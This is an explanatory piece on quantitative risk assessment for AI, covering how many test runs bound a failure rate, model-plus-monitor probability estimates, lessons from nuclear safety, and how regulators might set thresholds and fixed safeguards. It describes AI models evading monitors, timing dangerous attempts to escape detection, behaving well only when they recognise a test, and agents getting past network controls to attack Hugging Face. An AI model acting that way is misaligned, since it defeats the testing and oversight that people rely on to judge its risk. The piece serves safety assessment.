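A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, for example, five of the models had a clean record over a combined 44 runs. The rule gives an upper bound of about 7 percent on their combined rate. This is higher than the 3 percent that AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the clean record doesn't show that those five models were safer.

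A limit on catastrophes is far more demanding. If agents carry out a million tasks a year and the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the rate has to be below 1 in 10 billion tasks. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30 billion runs without a catastrophe. At 10 cents a run, the tests would cost $3 billion, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

PRA can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires the model to attempt a dangerous action and a separate monitor to miss it. About 3,000 clean runs would show that the model makes fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 runs. Another 3,000 staged attempts, all caught, would show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds limits the probability of catastrophe to 1 in a million per run after 6,000 tests, though with somewhat less confidence.

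The multiplication works only if the two failures are unrelated. A model trying to avoid detection might make its attempts when the monitor was likely to miss them. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to.

The bound also holds only if the test runs represent real use. They may be too easy, or leave out a language or a tool that customers rely on. Testers can correct these faults once they notice them, but it is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

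Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 100 real tasks, but recognises 999 out of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 100,000. A tester who ran it 30,000 times would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a rate below 1 in 10,000, although the rate in real tasks is at least 100 times higher. More runs of the same kind would mostly measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

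Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the workshop's participants listed it among their concerns about benchmarks. Testers can try to make their tests look more like real work, but they can't be sure this works. A developer could instead release the model to a few customers with limited permissions and watch what it does. The model would then have no test to recognise, but its failures would have real consequences, so this is only acceptable for failures that people can detect and reverse.

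### Whether nuclear methods fit AI

The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues gives several arguments against using nuclear methods for AI, beyond the difficulty of getting good numbers. So does *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the OECD's account of a discussion it held with AISI.

One difficulty is that nobody can list an AI system's failures in advance. Reactor engineers know what a reactor is for and roughly how it can go wrong, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Participants in both discussions raised this point, and those at the workshop added that an analyst who models only some of the scenarios will tend to underestimate the total risk. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack methods, risk models cover only part of the danger. For loss of control, analysts have no past cases to start from.

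Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly says of the *Reactor Safety Study* that first estimates are always imperfect and that publishing them lets people find the mistakes. Lewis's review group had also accepted that no event tree is ever complete.

The nuclear precedent is a good reason to start modelling AI risk, but not to trust the first results. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that its staff should not rely on the Reactor Safety Study's estimates as the main basis for any decision. Reactors also changed little for decades, which gave engineers time to discover what they had left out of their risk estimates, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

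Wisakanto and colleagues address the problem of missed scenarios more directly. Their method has assessors work through a system's aspects, so they don't have to start from the scenarios people already talk about. It should therefore miss fewer scenarios, though assessors can't tell how many it still misses.

Another objection is that attackers and defenders adapt. Unlike a failing pump, a criminal may choose the moment that would do the most damage. Adaptation also weakens the evidence from testing. A dangerous answer that appears once in a million random requests may look negligible, but an attacker who finds the right request can get that answer every time.

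Most risk models describe one typical attack on defences that never change. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* asked whether the number of attacks would soar if a method became very profitable, then fall as victims spent more on defence. The reply was that this was a fair point, but that asking experts for the total risk would probably be no better, because they would have to work out all these reactions in their heads. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently.

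Analysts could build the reactions into the risk model, but this would add many more uncertain numbers. The workshop's participants mostly favoured updating risk models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack. This is workable, but a comparison with a threshold can then go out of date after the AI system is released. The developer could no longer do much about that if anyone can download the system's weights.

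The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can validate AI risk models, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Insurers can check a flood model against actual floods, and nuclear analysts can at least check their figures for pumps and generators against real failures.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, in an *uplift study*, researchers give some novices access to an AI, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a task. The result can confirm or correct one step of an attack model. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones the estimate depends on, and compare models that different teams built separately. Predictions of large effects are easier to test. If a model implies that AI has increased cyber losses tenfold but recorded losses haven't changed,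 the model is probably wrong.

These checks are worth doing, but they work best on early steps and frequent harms. Two models can also produce similar estimates because they share a mistake. This is a particular danger when AI systems supply the estimates, because they are then helping to estimate the risk of systems like themselves.

Risk models that give different estimates of total risk may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. When they do, an analyst can use them to choose between safeguards, but not to compare an AI system's risk with a fixed limit. Similarly, the NRC's staff could still use the *Reactor Safety Study* to compare reactor designs.

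### When the range includes the limit

An estimate can be very uncertain and still settle a case that isn't close. If a risk is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, it is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. The difficulty comes when the range extends to both sides of the limit. Suppose assessors produce these estimates for three hypothetical models, with 95 percent confidence that the true risk is below the upper figure:

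| Model | Central estimate per year | Upper estimate per year | Upper estimate below 1 in 10,000? | Central estimate at least ten times below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 | No | Yes |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | Yes | Yes |

All three models have central estimates within the limit. A regulator who compares the upper estimate with the limit would reject model B, even though it is probably safer than A. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, who can pay for more research to narrow the range. The workshop's participants thought thresholds may need such a cautious estimate, whereas a rough one is often enough for deciding which safeguard to add first.

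But the rule also rewards overconfidence. Model B would pass if its assessors claimed to be surer than they were. Rasmussen's team greatly understated its error bounds, and SaferAI found that some of its experts gave narrow ranges even when their answers were far from everyone else's. The developer therefore shouldn't choose the range.

A *margin* is simpler. The regulator requires the central estimate to be well below the limit, perhaps by a factor of ten, and doesn't ask for a range. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to leave a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. A single factor suits systems that analysts understand about equally well, but in the table it would allow B, whose risk could be twice the limit, and block A, whose risk is almost certainly not above it.

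It is reasonable to demand more caution when a mistake would be permanent. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it if the risk estimate is wrong, so a modest margin below the threshold may be enough. Publishing the weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to compare the upper estimate of the risk with the threshold.

Both rules assume that the estimate covers the whole risk, but most current estimates don't. An estimate that leaves out scenarios can show that a model exceeds a limit but not that it stays within it. Suppose a government allowed a model to add $100 million a year to expected cyber damage. Halstead and Righetti's figure of at least $1 billion for worms alone would justify blocking a model with the ability they describe from release without safeguards, even if the figure were five times too high. If the government allowed $20 billion, the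 same figure wouldn't justify approval, because it leaves out ransomware, fraud and espionage.

When an estimate can't show whether the risk is below the threshold, a regulator can fall back on *fixed safeguards*, which a developer must have whatever the estimated risk. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine such safeguards with probabilities. For example, a regulator might require an AI developer to test dangerous abilities only on machines not connected to the internet, or to offer the most powerful cyber tools only to vetted customers. An inspector can check either one without knowing how likely an attack is.

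The worm survey gives some idea of what such requirements could achieve. The median respondent thought the risk would be lower if the developer kept a model on its own servers behind safeguards instead of releasing it openly, and also if vetted defenders got the model four months before everyone else. Respondents disagreed about how much lower, since some expected skilled attackers to get around the safeguards and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

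Fixed safeguards are also harder to guarantee for AI than for machines that engineers design part by part. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand, and call for research into provably safe systems. Until such systems exist, the most dependable requirements are probably those that apply to a model's surroundings, such as its network connections and permissions. Even these need testing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got past the controls OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet.
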